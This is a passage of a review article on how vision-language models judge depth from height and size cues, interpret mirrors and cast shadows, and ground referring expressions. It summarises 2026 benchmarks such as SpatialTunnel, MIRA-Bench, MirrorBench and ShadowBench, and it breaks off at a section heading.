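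Photographs can't show whether models do this, because an object on a shelf may also be smaller or partly hidden. So Min and colleagues rendered SpatialTunnel, a square corridor with the camera on its central axis. Two objects stay at fixed depths while each moves through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling. This gives 256 arrangements with the same correct answer, and they rendered each one 12 times with different colours, shapes and lighting. They asked about every image in four ways, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no".

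The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Some rows show versions of models that Min and colleagues trained further on 2 million questions about spatial relations. RoboRefer is a robotics model built on NVILA-Lite-2B and trained on more than 20 million samples, some of which included measured depth.

| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench: consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench: counter | SpatialTunnel: consistent | SpatialTunnel: counter |
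|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 51.0 | 41.9 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, trained further | 60.7 | 41.1 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained further | 60.9 | 24.0 | 68.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2, default | – | – | 67.3 | 55.2 |
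| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | – | – | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 90.5 | 93.3 |

Every model tested on the photographs did worse on the counter questions. The depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench have four options, so the further-trained Qwen2.5-VL's 24.0% is no better than guessing. In the tunnel, where guessing would score 50%, both versions of this model score well below that on counter examples, as would be expected if height often determined the answer.

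The strongest models nearly close the gap in the tunnel but not in the photographs. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the gap is 31.6 points on EmbSpatial-Bench, 7.3 on CV-Bench and 5 in the tunnel. Part of the EmbSpatial gap may therefore come from other things that make its counter questions hard. Such a model might also handle height well among a few plain solids but less well in a cluttered room. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

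More training on spatial questions did not reliably narrow the gap. On EmbSpatial-Bench, NVILA's gap rose from 21.9 to 42.2 points after 80,000 questions and fell to 19.6 after 2 million, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 22.1 to 36.9. A model can also have a small gap because it gives the same answer to every question, which would explain why Molmo scored exactly 50.0% on both halves of the tunnel test after 80,000 questions.

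Training can also strengthen a model's reliance on another cue, object size. In a second version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues varied the sizes of the objects and scored each model by the probability it gave to the right answer. Further training on 2 million questions raised Molmo's average score from 0.59 to 0.80. But the trained model scored 0.89 when the farther object was much smaller than the nearer one and 0.64 when it was much larger. That gap of 0.25 was up from 0.06 before the training.

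### "Above" and "far" inside the network

Danier and colleagues had earlier used probes to look for depth cues inside vision networks. For height, the probe had to locate the horizon in photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees. For texture, it had to pick the nearer of two regions on a textured plane, and the images were flipped at random so that the higher region wasn't always the farther one. Depth Anything V2 ranked first of the 20 networks, but none did consistently well on all six cues. These probes couldn't show which cue determines an answer when two cues conflict.

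Min and colleagues looked at how VLMs represent the relations themselves. They put each question to a model twice with the objects swapped, such as "Is the cup to the left or right of the lamp?" and "Is the lamp to the left or right of the cup?" At the end of each question they recorded the network's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and subtracted one state from the other. Since the image is the same both times, the difference should mostly reflect the change in the relation. Averaging over many images gave one direction each for "above", "below", "far" and "close". They then calculated an entanglement index:

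E = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. "Above" and "below" were almost exactly opposite, and so were "far" and "close", so E is roughly the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". E was between 0.54 and 0.61 for the versions of NVILA, an angle of about 55 degrees, and 0.36 for RoboRefer, or 69 degrees. "Left" and "right" were nearly at right angles to all the others.

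Min and colleagues call this vertical-distance entanglement. The index alone does not predict errors, since the original Molmo had the lowest value, 0.28, and still got only 34.9% of the counter questions in EmbSpatial-Bench right. A better predictor was how consistent the "far" direction is from one image to the next. Measured in the tunnel, this consistency had correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 with accuracy on the counter questions of the two photographic benchmarks. However, most of the models were versions of the same three, so these correlations are based on fewer independent cases than there were models.

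### Depth that a model encodes but does not use

A network could give a wrong answer because it never encoded the depth, or because it encoded the depth but based its answer on another cue. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They rendered rooms with a chequered floor and two simple solids between 2.5 and 7 m away. Their generator sets each solid's depth, apparent size and height in the image independently, then calculates the physical size and position that would produce them.

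The experiment used 500 scenes of each of four types, with two solids in each scene. In the consistent scenes, the nearer solid looked larger and was lower in the image. In the height conflicts, the nearer solid was higher and both looked the same size. In the size conflicts, the nearer solid looked smaller and both were at the same height. In the fourth type, neither size nor height was related to depth. The experiment also used pairs of objects from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with depth measured by a sensor. The pairs selected to match the first three types included 305 consistent pairs, 209 size conflicts and 144 height conflicts.

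All eleven VLMs did much worse on scenes with conflicting cues than on consistent ones, and eight of them dropped further on height conflicts than on size conflicts. On the rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 94.4% on consistent scenes to 50.2% on size conflicts and 42.8% on height conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 42.0% and 7.4%. The drops were smaller on photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% on consistent scenes, 77.5% on size conflicts and 75.0% on height conflicts.

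The rendered scenes are hard tests because the solids can hang in mid-air, and when size and height mislead or cancel out, a model has to rely on haze, lighting and the surrounding room to answer correctly. The same Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on a sample of SpatialTunnel images, scoring 89.4%.

To test whether the network had encoded the depth, Zou and Marttinen averaged its internal features over each object, giving c_A and c_B. They fitted a direction w to scenes in which neither size nor height was related to depth, so that the probe could not rely on either cue. The readout is z = w · (c_A − c_B), and a positive z predicts that object A is nearer. On the rendered height conflicts, this readout was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the model's own answers.

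The readout depended on the picture. When Zou and Marttinen replaced the photographs of height conflicts with plain grey images, its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%. The readout was also as accurate for object combinations the probe had never been fitted on as it was overall, so it wasn't relying on facts such as cups usually being nearer than sofas.

Next they strengthened the signal inside the network. If z indicated that A was nearer, they shifted A's features along w and B's features the opposite way, without using the correct answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the shift for four of the nine models they applied it to.

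| Model | Rendered height conflicts | Photographs, height conflicts | Photographs, both cues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 84.6 → 84.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, shifting the features in random directions had almost no effect. Simpler remedies did not work as well either. Telling the model to ignore the two cues lowered its score on rendered height conflicts to 36.0%, and giving it a predicted depth map raised the score only to 51.8%.

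On the rendered scenes, the depth information was present and several models could be made to use it. The results on photographs give weaker support, since Gemma-4-31B got worse and InternVL3-8B barely changed. The shift is also large compared with the features themselves. Shifting features in this direction can change an answer, but an unmodified model may normally base its answer on something else. A drawback of using the shift as a repair is that someone must first supply the outlines of both objects.

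### One cue at a time, and the habit of answering "near"

*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) starts from images with no usable depth cue and adds cues one at a time. Each scene has five objects of the same kind. One, the target, is either larger and farther away than the rest or smaller and nearer, so that all five look the same size from one camera position. Raising the camera then adds the height cue, moving it sideways makes objects overlap, and directional light makes near objects cast shadows on far ones.

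The resulting dataset, O3-D, has about 37,000 images covering eight single cues and 28 pairs of cues. The task is to judge whether a marked target is closer or farther than the others. Guessing scores 50%, and the 12 VLMs averaged 51.7% with one cue and 52.8% with two. The small version of Depth Anything V2 scored 65.4% with one cue and 74.5% with two. It was right 99.4% of the time with height alone and 90.8% with relative size alone, but close to chance on overlap, shadows and texture. The depth model therefore seems to depend on largely the same two cues that mislead VLMs.

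The comparison somewhat favours the depth model, because Liu and colleagues gave it the exact outlines of the objects, while the VLMs had to find the objects from coloured markers. There was also some variation around the VLMs' average. GPT-4.1 mini scored 72.3% with the height cue, clearly above chance. Most of the others were small open models, several from 2023 or 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about newer systems such as GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

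Why did these models make so little use of height, when other VLMs follow it even to a wrong answer? One likely reason is that their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Liu and colleagues measured the preference for "near" or "far" as

bias = (accuracy when the target is far) − (accuracy when the target is near)

The bias score runs from −1, for a model that always answers "near", to 1, for one that always answers "far". Either model would get 50% of a balanced test right. The tested models scored between about −0.7 and 0.2, with most on the "near" side. Stronger cues reliably reduced the bias of Depth Anything V2, but not of any VLM.

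The preference also changed with the form of the question. When the target was far, Phi-3.5 was right 34.7% of the time when choosing between "closer" and "farther", but 90.0% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target was behind the others. A tendency to answer "yes" would explain most of the difference. In early trials, the models almost always chose "not sure" when it was an option, so Liu and colleagues removed it. Many of the recorded answers may therefore be forced guesses.

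Some of the bias could still come from the images. The target is always near the centre, and an earlier study found that people tend to judge central points in photographs as nearer. Liu and colleagues calculate a human bias of −0.43 from that study, though nobody measured human bias on their own images.

A constant preference for "near" can't produce the gaps that Min and colleagues or Zou and Marttinen found between consistent and counter examples. Both studies balanced or randomised the order of the answers or the wording, so the preference would lower accuracy equally on both kinds of example. But it would make any real use of a cue harder to detect.

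### Where the height cue enters the model

A VLM has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and gives each one a code for its row and column. The language model receives the patches as a sequence and gives them its own position numbers. Either part could supply the information that one object is higher than another. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts' contributions by changing only the position codes, not the pixels.

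In an image with 32 rows of patches, numbered 0 to 31, mirroring the row codes gives a patch in row 5 the code for row 26. Cui and colleagues first mirrored the column codes in the same way to study left and right. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, mirroring the encoder's column codes produced the same answer as actually mirroring the photograph on 84% to 93% of questions. Mirroring the language model's position numbers changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the mirrored photograph.

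The depth test used 314 CV-Bench questions and covered only two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, so the result doesn't extend to InternVL. In the 7B model, mirroring the encoder's row codes changed 43.9% of the answers, compared with 19.7% for its column codes and 6.1% for the language model's row numbers. Mirroring the encoder's row codes changed 51.0% of the answers that agreed with the height rule and 17.2% of those that went against it.

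This makes the encoder's row codes the likely route by which height affects the answer in this model. A control experiment doesn't support the further conclusion that mirroring the rows turns "higher means farther" into "higher means closer". When Cui and colleagues shuffled or shifted the rows instead, fewer answers changed, but 94.0% of those that did switched to the higher object being closer, compared with 95.2% for the mirror. Most of the original answers had put the higher object farther away, and with only two options, those answers could change only to "closer". Removing the height cue would therefore look much the same as reversing it.

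The intervention also disrupts counting, which doesn't depend on which way up the image is. Mirroring the rows lowered accuracy on counting questions by more than 20 points in both models. The depth effect was weaker in the 3B model, and the difference between answers that follow the rule and those that don't did not appear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

### Is following the height cue a mistake?

Cui and colleagues also defend the models. On the CV-Bench depth questions where the rule gives a clear answer, the higher object is farther 84.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers followed the rule 84.9% of the time and the 3B model's 81.6%. By this measure, neither model relies too much on height. One result from Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes fits this view. As they moved the farther object lower in the image, the probability that a model called it nearer rose gradually, as it should if height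 is one piece of evidence among several.

But a model can match the overall rate and still make many errors. If the rule gets 85 of 100 questions right, a perfect model follows it on exactly those 85. Another model might follow it on 75 of them and on 10 of the 15 where the rule is wrong. That model would also follow the rule on 85 questions, but it would get 20 wrong, including two-thirds of the conflicts. Cui and colleagues accept that the models only partly recognise conflicts and lose accuracy on them.

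How much weight height deserves depends on what other evidence a model has. In the photographs Zou and Marttinen drew on, the lower of two clearly separated objects was the nearer one in 76.3% of pairs. Their readout from Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 84.5% of test pairs. If the readout's errors were unrelated to those of the height cue, the two would disagree on about 32 of every 100 pairs, and the readout would be right on 20 of those. The readout would then be only modestly more reliable when they disagreed, so it is reasonable to give height considerable weight in ordinary photographs. There is much less reason to do so in the rendered rooms, where the readout was right on 99% of height conflicts, although few training photographs would resemble a room in which height and distance are unrelated.

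How much these errors matter depends on where the system is used. Counter examples make up about 11% of both benchmarks, so a model whose accuracy on them fell from 95% to 50% would lose only about 5 points overall. They would probably be much more common in a kitchen with wall cupboards, hanging pans and open shelves. The errors would also tend to repeat. A robot that photographs the same shelf ten times from the same spot gets the same misleading height each time, so averaging its answers would not correct the error.

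## Question sets on mirrors and cast shadows

To understand a mirror or a shadow, a system has to relate one part of an image to something elsewhere. It must match a reflected lamp with the real lamp in front of the mirror, and a shadow with a light that is often outside the image. Depth benchmarks score mirror pixels only on distance. In 2026, several research groups tested whether VLMs can also identify what a reflection or shadow belongs to.

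### Photographs of mirrors with depth maps

MIRA-Bench, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, has 1,011 photographs of 525 scenes. Most come from existing collections of mirror images. The team took the other 430 to add convex mirrors, car side mirrors, water surfaces and night scenes. Each photograph has a depth map from a sensor, and the pair is called an RGB-D image. Annotators outlined every reflective surface and numbered each object, real or reflected. In the main test, the models received the photograph and the depth map, with a mask marking the mirror region on both, so they didn't have to find the mirror themselves.

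The 14,140 questions fall into three levels. At the first level, a model has to decide whether an object is visible directly, only in a reflection, or both ways, and match reflected objects to real ones. The second level covers the positions of real objects seen through reflections, the number of objects in a given direction, and whether a reflection reveals a hidden side of an object. The third level covers action, and a model has to judge whether an object is within reach, choose the camera's next movement, or decide whether moving in a given direction risks a collision.

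The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the eight tasks and on the whole benchmark.

| | Visibility | Matching | Position | Next movement | Collision risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, photograph and depth map | 92.3 | 90.5 | 85.0 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| People, photograph only | 85.1 | 82.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 37.4 | 48.4 | 16.8 | 39.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 |
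| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 31.7 | 39.3 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5 | 42.7 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 54.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 32.5 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-8B (open) | 21.6 | 19.1 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 30.9 | 22.9 |
| Guessing | 12.3 | 15.0 | 3.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 14.1 |

A model gets credit for an object in the visibility score only if it correctly answers all three yes-or-no questions about it, one for each possibility. The guessing level of 12.3% is based on three independent guesses. But exactly one of the three answers is "yes", so a model that picked one possibility at random and answered consistently would score 33%. Of the ten models tested, only Gemini-3.8-Flash scored higher.

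The counting scores, which the table leaves out, are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had the lowest overall score of all ten models but the highest counting score, 31.0%, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.4. That would be odd if the task mainly measured understanding of reflections, but a model could also get such a score by habitually answering with a common number.

### A mirror question step by step

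Suppose a camera faces a wall mirror squarely from 2 m away. In the mirror, a lamp appears 3.5 m from the camera and 0.6 m to the right. A low stool stands in plain view, 1.2 m away and 0.3 m to the left. In one MIRA-Bench template, the model must say where the real lamp is relative to the stool. The answer has three parts: left, aligned or right; above, aligned or below; and in front, at the same depth or behind.

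The lamp's image lies inside the mirror region, so the lamp is not where it appears to be. With the mirror at distance D, an object that appears at depth Z is really at depth

Z′ = 2D − Z = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 m

Because the mirror faces the camera squarely, the lamp and its reflection have the same height and sideways position. The real lamp is therefore 0.5 m ahead of the camera and 0.6 m to the right, which puts it closer to the camera than the stool is. If it also stands higher than the stool, the correct answer is "right, above, in front".

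A model that treats the reflection as a real lamp would answer "right, above, behind". It would get two of the three parts right but score zero, because the main results count only complete answers. This may be one reason the open models scored between 0.4% and 4.4% on this task, close to the 1 in 27 expected from guessing.

A model has to work out which way a mirror faces, because swapping "in front" and "behind" whenever there is a mirror wouldn't solve the problem. If the mirror hung on a side wall 1 m to the camera's right, a lamp that appeared 1.6 m to the right would really be 0.4 m to the right, at the same depth.

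The same mistake leads to a wrong movement. The real lamp is about 50 degrees to the right, outside the view of most cameras, so the camera should rotate right to see it. A model that mistook the reflection for the lamp would move forward, towards the glass. Nine of the ten models scored below chance at choosing the next movement, which suggests a systematic error. Yin and colleagues don't report which wrong movements the models chose, so this explanation is a guess.

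### How a depth map can add to the error

A depth sensor is normally a useful check on a misleading picture, but at a mirror it gives the distance to the reflection, so the depth map contains the same error as the picture. A model that relies on the depth map could therefore classify a move towards the glass as safe.

Yin and colleagues tested how the depth map affected Qwen3.5-9B, a small openly available VLM. The model answered 52.6% of the collision questions correctly with the photograph alone, and 36.0% when the depth map was added. All the published collision scores are multiples of 1/175, which suggests that there were 175 questions and that the model answered 29 fewer correctly with the depth map. A drop of that size is unlikely to be noise.

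The evidence for a broader effect is weak. Over the whole benchmark, the depth map lowered the model's score only from 30.3% to 29.6%, and it raised accuracy on whether objects are within reach from 57.2% to 61.4%. On 10,000 control questions about photographs without reflective surfaces, the depth map lowered the same model's accuracy by about half a point, nearly the same as the overall loss in mirror scenes. The control covered spatial relations but not collision risk, so it can't show whether a depth map would also hurt collision judgements in a room with no mirror.

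The depth map affected other models differently. On a smaller set of questions, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 54.5% to 55.0%. SpatialRGPT, a model designed to use depth, improved from 37.5% to 39.3%. People improved much more, from 85.0% to 90.7% overall, presumably because they can ignore the depth map at the mirror and use it everywhere else. Some of their gain may come from how the test was made, because the annotators consulted the same depth maps when deciding the correct answers to the spatial questions.

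### When the mirror is already marked

Adding a mask of the mirror to the photograph raised Qwen3.5-9B's overall score by only one point, to 31.3%. Its score rose from 39.8% to 42.7% on matching questions and from 2.1% to 3.2% on position questions. These small gains suggest that failing to notice the mirror isn't the model's main problem. A robot builder therefore can't expect to fix such a model just by adding a separate mirror detector, because the model would still have to work out the mirror's orientation and match each reflection to a real object.

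The model may also have made little use of the mask. Every visibility question depends partly on whether an object is inside the mirror. The mask shows this, yet the visibility score barely changed (32.2% without the mask and 32.6% with it). In another comparison, the same model scored 33.0% when a drawn box marked the object but 27.9% when a separate mask did, so it may be poor at interpreting masks.

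Errors on the simpler questions about visibility and position explain only some of the wrong decisions about reach and movement. Yin and colleagues linked the two kinds of question when they concerned the same object. GPT-5.4 got 63.9% of the decisions wrong when it had missed at least one of the linked simpler questions, and 45.3% wrong when it had answered them all correctly, so a model may choose the wrong movement even after locating the object correctly.

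### Agents that look for their own reflection

The reflections in MIRA-Bench belong to furniture and other objects, but a robot may also see itself in a mirror and must not mistake its reflection for another robot. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use on animals. The paper presents it as a test of a practical ability and makes no claim about self-awareness. The model has to bind a colour it sees in the mirror to its own body.

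A VLM controls a humanoid robot in a simulated room and sees through the robot's camera, which never directly shows the colour of the robot's body. The room contains an unlabelled mirror and three coloured cubes. At each step, the model can move forwards or backwards, turn by 30 degrees, or finish by choosing a nearby cube. It succeeds if, within 100 steps, it chooses the cube that matches the robot's body colour. The prompt includes an instruction to use "mirror evidence", so the model does not have to think of looking for a mirror.

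There were 21 attempts for each model in each condition. A model that always guessed would choose the right cube about seven times.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror, false colour in prompt | Mirror, other robots present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
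| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly passed the basic test. The two Gemma models also did much better with the mirror than without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same either way, choosing the right cube nine times with the mirror and eight times without it.

Removing the mirror shows how much of the success comes from guessing. Claude chose the correct cube 11 times without the mirror. A pure guesser would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so one such result among eight models isn't surprising. Claude also named a body colour in every attempt, although it had no evidence for any colour. Scores far below seven, the average for guessing, aren't necessarily bad here, because the prompt tells the model to finish only when it has enough evidence. Gemma 4 31B chose a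 cube in only 4 of its 21 attempts.

Gemma 4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every attempt but succeeded in only 12. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that models usually fail at using the reflection, though some also ran out of time. Ministral chose a cube in only 3 of its attempts with the mirror, and 2 of those choices were correct.

In the third condition, the prompt began with a false statement that the model was a robot of a different colour. Claude's successes fell from 19 to 3, although it saw the mirror every time. The false statement may have stopped Claude from identifying the reflection as its own, since a model that accepts that it is red would take a blue robot in the mirror to be another robot. Alternatively, Claude may have recognised its reflection but deferred to its instructions. We can't tell which explanation is right from the choice of cube, although Claude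 named its true colour in only 29% of these attempts.

When the room held up to six other robots, a model could find its own reflection by moving and checking which figure moved with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 15 times in this test, compared with 9 in the basic one. There is no obvious reason why extra robots would help, and with so few attempts the difference may be due to chance.

A fifth condition added clutter that partly hid the reflection. Claude was correct in 10 of 21 attempts and every other model in 5 or fewer. Ziliotto and colleagues interpret this as a lack of robustness, but the prompt had also changed. It asked the model to explore the room and observe the other robots, and did not ask for its own colour.

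A second simulated test is closer to the animal version. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts a mark on a simulated body in front of a mirror, and the model has to move the body's hand to the mark. The easiest prompt mentions the mirror and sets out the reasoning steps, while the hardest reveals neither the mirror nor that the mark is on the model's own body. Averaged over four prompt versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate of 18 models, at 17.0%. People succeeded every time, and random movements succeeded 1.5% of the time.

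Success in this test also depends on steering the hand. Gemini-2.5-Pro brought the hand closer to the mark on 59% of its steps, compared with 49% for random movements and 87% for people, and reached the mark in 15.5% of attempts. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to connect the reflection with its body.

### Three questions about one shadow

A shadow presents a similar problem, since its direction makes sense only in relation to the light. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, built ShadowBench to separate seeing a shadow from understanding it. They started with pairs of photographs taken before and after someone placed an object in the scene. Dividing the brightness of the second photograph by that of the first isolates the shadow. If a patch of pavement has a value of 200 without the object and 120 in its shadow, the shadow's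 opacity is

α = 1 − 120/200 = 0.4

Multiplying the clean pavement by 1 − α restores the shadow, and skipping this step leaves the scene without one. Flipping the object and its shadow left to right over a fixed background makes the shadow point the wrong way. After automatic checks and human review, 458 of 2,715 scenes remained.

The three tasks are easiest to follow in a single scene. Suppose a suitcase stands beside a bollard on a sunny pavement.

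In the first task, the model has to say which way the suitcase's visible shadow falls: left, down or right. The centre of the shadow is 120 pixels to the right of the suitcase's base and 30 pixels below it, so the shadow falls at an angle of 14 degrees below horizontal. Any angle within 45 degrees of the rightward direction counts as "right", so "right" is the correct answer.

In the second task, the suitcase has no shadow, and the model has to infer where one would fall. The bollard's shadow still points right and slightly down. The sun casts parallel shadows on level ground, so if the two objects are close together, the suitcase's shadow should point almost the same way, and the answer is again "right".

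In the image for the third task, the suitcase is mirrored and its shadow points left. The bollard's shadow still points right, and one sun can't produce both, so the suitcase's shadow is inconsistent with the scene. Mirroring turned it by 152 degrees, about the median for the benchmark. Mirroring would hardly change a shadow that points straight down in the image, but only 14 scenes have a shadow close to that direction, and leaving them out did not alter the results.

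Morita and colleagues pose the third task in two ways. A model either answers yes or no about a single image, or sees the correct and mirrored versions side by side and picks the correct one. They show every pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the left image scores exactly 50%.

| | Read direction | Infer direction | Consistent, yes or no | Consistent, choose from pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
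| People | 93.2 | 85.7 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 88.6 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 86.8 | 42.0 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B (open) | 86.6 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 75.8 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 55.2 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, which average a model's accuracy over the possible correct answers, so a model can't score well by repeating one answer. With the shadow removed, Gemma-4-26B answered "right" for 84% of scenes. It was correct on 93% of the scenes where the correct answer was "right", 28% where it was "down" and 10% where it was "left", which gives a balanced accuracy of about 44%. Of the 19 open models, 14 each gave one direction for at least 80% of scenes.

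The models can detect shadows but have difficulty with their direction. When choosing between an image with the correct shadow and one with no shadow, the open models averaged 80%. Gemini-3.1-pro was the clearest exception on direction, picking the correct image in both orders for 45.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 did so for only 17.2%, because it chose the second option 85% of the time.

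Mirroring the object also swaps its lit and dark sides, so the third task might depend on shading as well as the shadow. To check this, Morita and colleagues rotated only the shadow. The open models scored 64.0%, but a rotated shadow often has a shape that the object could not cast, which reveals the answer. The team had an image editor redraw the shadow shapes and kept the 98 edits without visible flaws. The models scored 52.3% on these, about the same as on the mirrored images.

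### Reasoning steps and borrowed shadows

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, made almost no difference here, though it often improves results on problems with several steps. Morita and colleagues tried a general instruction to reason step by step and a more specific one that listed clues such as neighbouring shadows and the sky. Both raised the open models' average on inferring direction by 0.4 points. On choosing from a pair, the general instruction lowered the average by 1.0 point and the specific one lowered it by 0.4.

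Their explanation is that the models lack knowledge of how light and shadow are related. Writing out the steps helps only if the model can get each one right. In the suitcase scene, a model could write "use the bollard's shadow" and still get the direction of the suitcase's shadow wrong.

The team then looked for this knowledge in image generators, which have to produce plausible shadows during training. A VLM writes an instruction for FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, an image editing model, to add the missing shadow, without specifying its direction. FLUX draws the shadow, and the VLM reads which way it points. This turns the second task into the first, which the VLM does much better.

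The open models' average score on inferring direction rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 42.0% to 79.7%. In the third task, the VLM picked the image that matched the shadow FLUX had drawn. The average on this task rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, and Gemma-4-31B reached 89.6%, close to the human score.

A control shows that the direction came from FLUX. For ten of the models, Morita and colleagues replaced FLUX's shadow with one pointing in a random direction, and accuracy fell to 30.7%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy was 67.9% with a shadow in the true direction and 65.0% with FLUX's own shadow. People judged that 85.9% of FLUX's shadows fell in the right direction. Three other image generators also did well above chance.

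These results show that the photographs contain enough information to infer the direction, but they leave open whether the VLMs encode it. A vision encoder might encode the lighting while the language model fails to use it, and chain-of-thought prompting could fail in that case too. Zou and Marttinen found a gap of this kind for depth, and *Pixels to Principles* (2025) reports a similar one for questions about whether events are physically plausible. In the 2025 paper, simple classifiers could recover relevant information from the vision encoders, but the language models often failed to use it. A probe trained on the ShadowBench images could test whether the vision encoders capture the direction.

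The procedure is a slow fix because each edit takes 5 to 25 seconds. The third task also includes a correct image for the VLM to choose, which a robot looking at a single scene would not have.

### Which models and scenes the tests cover

None of these tests includes the most capable models available in October 2026. The newest model tested is Gemini-3.8-Flash, from September 2026, which appears only in MIRA-Bench. GPT-5.4 is from March 2026. ShadowBench tested GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-pro in June 2026, but tried chain-of-thought prompting and the FLUX procedure only on open models. The two simulated mirror tests include Claude models, but neither set of photographs was used to test them.

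The scores may soon be out of date. In MIRA-Bench, Gemini-3.8-Flash chose the right next movement 39.6% of the time, while none of the other nine models exceeded 15.0%. But it did no better than Gemini-2.5-Pro on position questions, so a newer model doesn't necessarily improve on every task.

All four studies are recent preprints, and each uses its own dataset. Yin and colleagues report no error bars. The human scores on ShadowBench come from three students who each answered questions about 80 scenes per task. The benchmark covers only the direction of a shadow in the image and leaves out soft shadows and scenes with several lights.

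Both sets also contain only still photographs, which lack evidence that a moving robot would have. A robot that drives straight at a mirror at 0.5 m per second sees its reflection approach at 1 m per second, whereas an opening into another room would show no reflection.

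## Tests of whether a phrase is tied to the right object

To test whether a model ties words to the right object, researchers give it a photograph and a referring expression, such as "the cup beside the lamp", and ask it to draw a box around the one object that fits. The usual score is the percentage of boxes whose intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5.

This score doesn't distinguish a box around the wrong object from a loose box around the correct one. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model draws a box of 150 by 150 pixels centred on the correct cup. The boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 22,500, so the IoU is 0.44. The model gets no credit, just as if it had boxed the cup on the shelf.

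### Why high RefCOCO scores are weak evidence

The standard tests have long been RefCOCO and its variants RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which use everyday photographs. Recent VLMs often score about 90% on them. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ref-Adv* that a model can reach such scores without understanding the whole phrase.

The phrases average only 3.6 words in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, and 8.4 in RefCOCOg. A phrase like "left cup" gives a model very little to check. In most cases, the photograph contains just one distractor, which Dong and colleagues define as another object of the same category as the target. A model that uses only the word "cup" would then be right about half the time.

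Longer phrases don't necessarily make the test harder, because many of their details are redundant. If a photograph shows two men and only one holds a racket, a model can find "the tall man in the blue shirt holding a racket" from the racket alone. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy can even rise with the length of the phrase, since each extra detail gives the model another way to identify the target.

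The complaint about distractors is less clear-cut than the one about length. RefCOCO averages 3.99 distractors per image, almost the same as the 4.01 in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. Their claim that most RefCOCO cases have only one distractor could still be true if a few very crowded images raise the average. The more important difference between the two tests is probably how closely the distractors match the phrase.

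### Building phrases around a near miss

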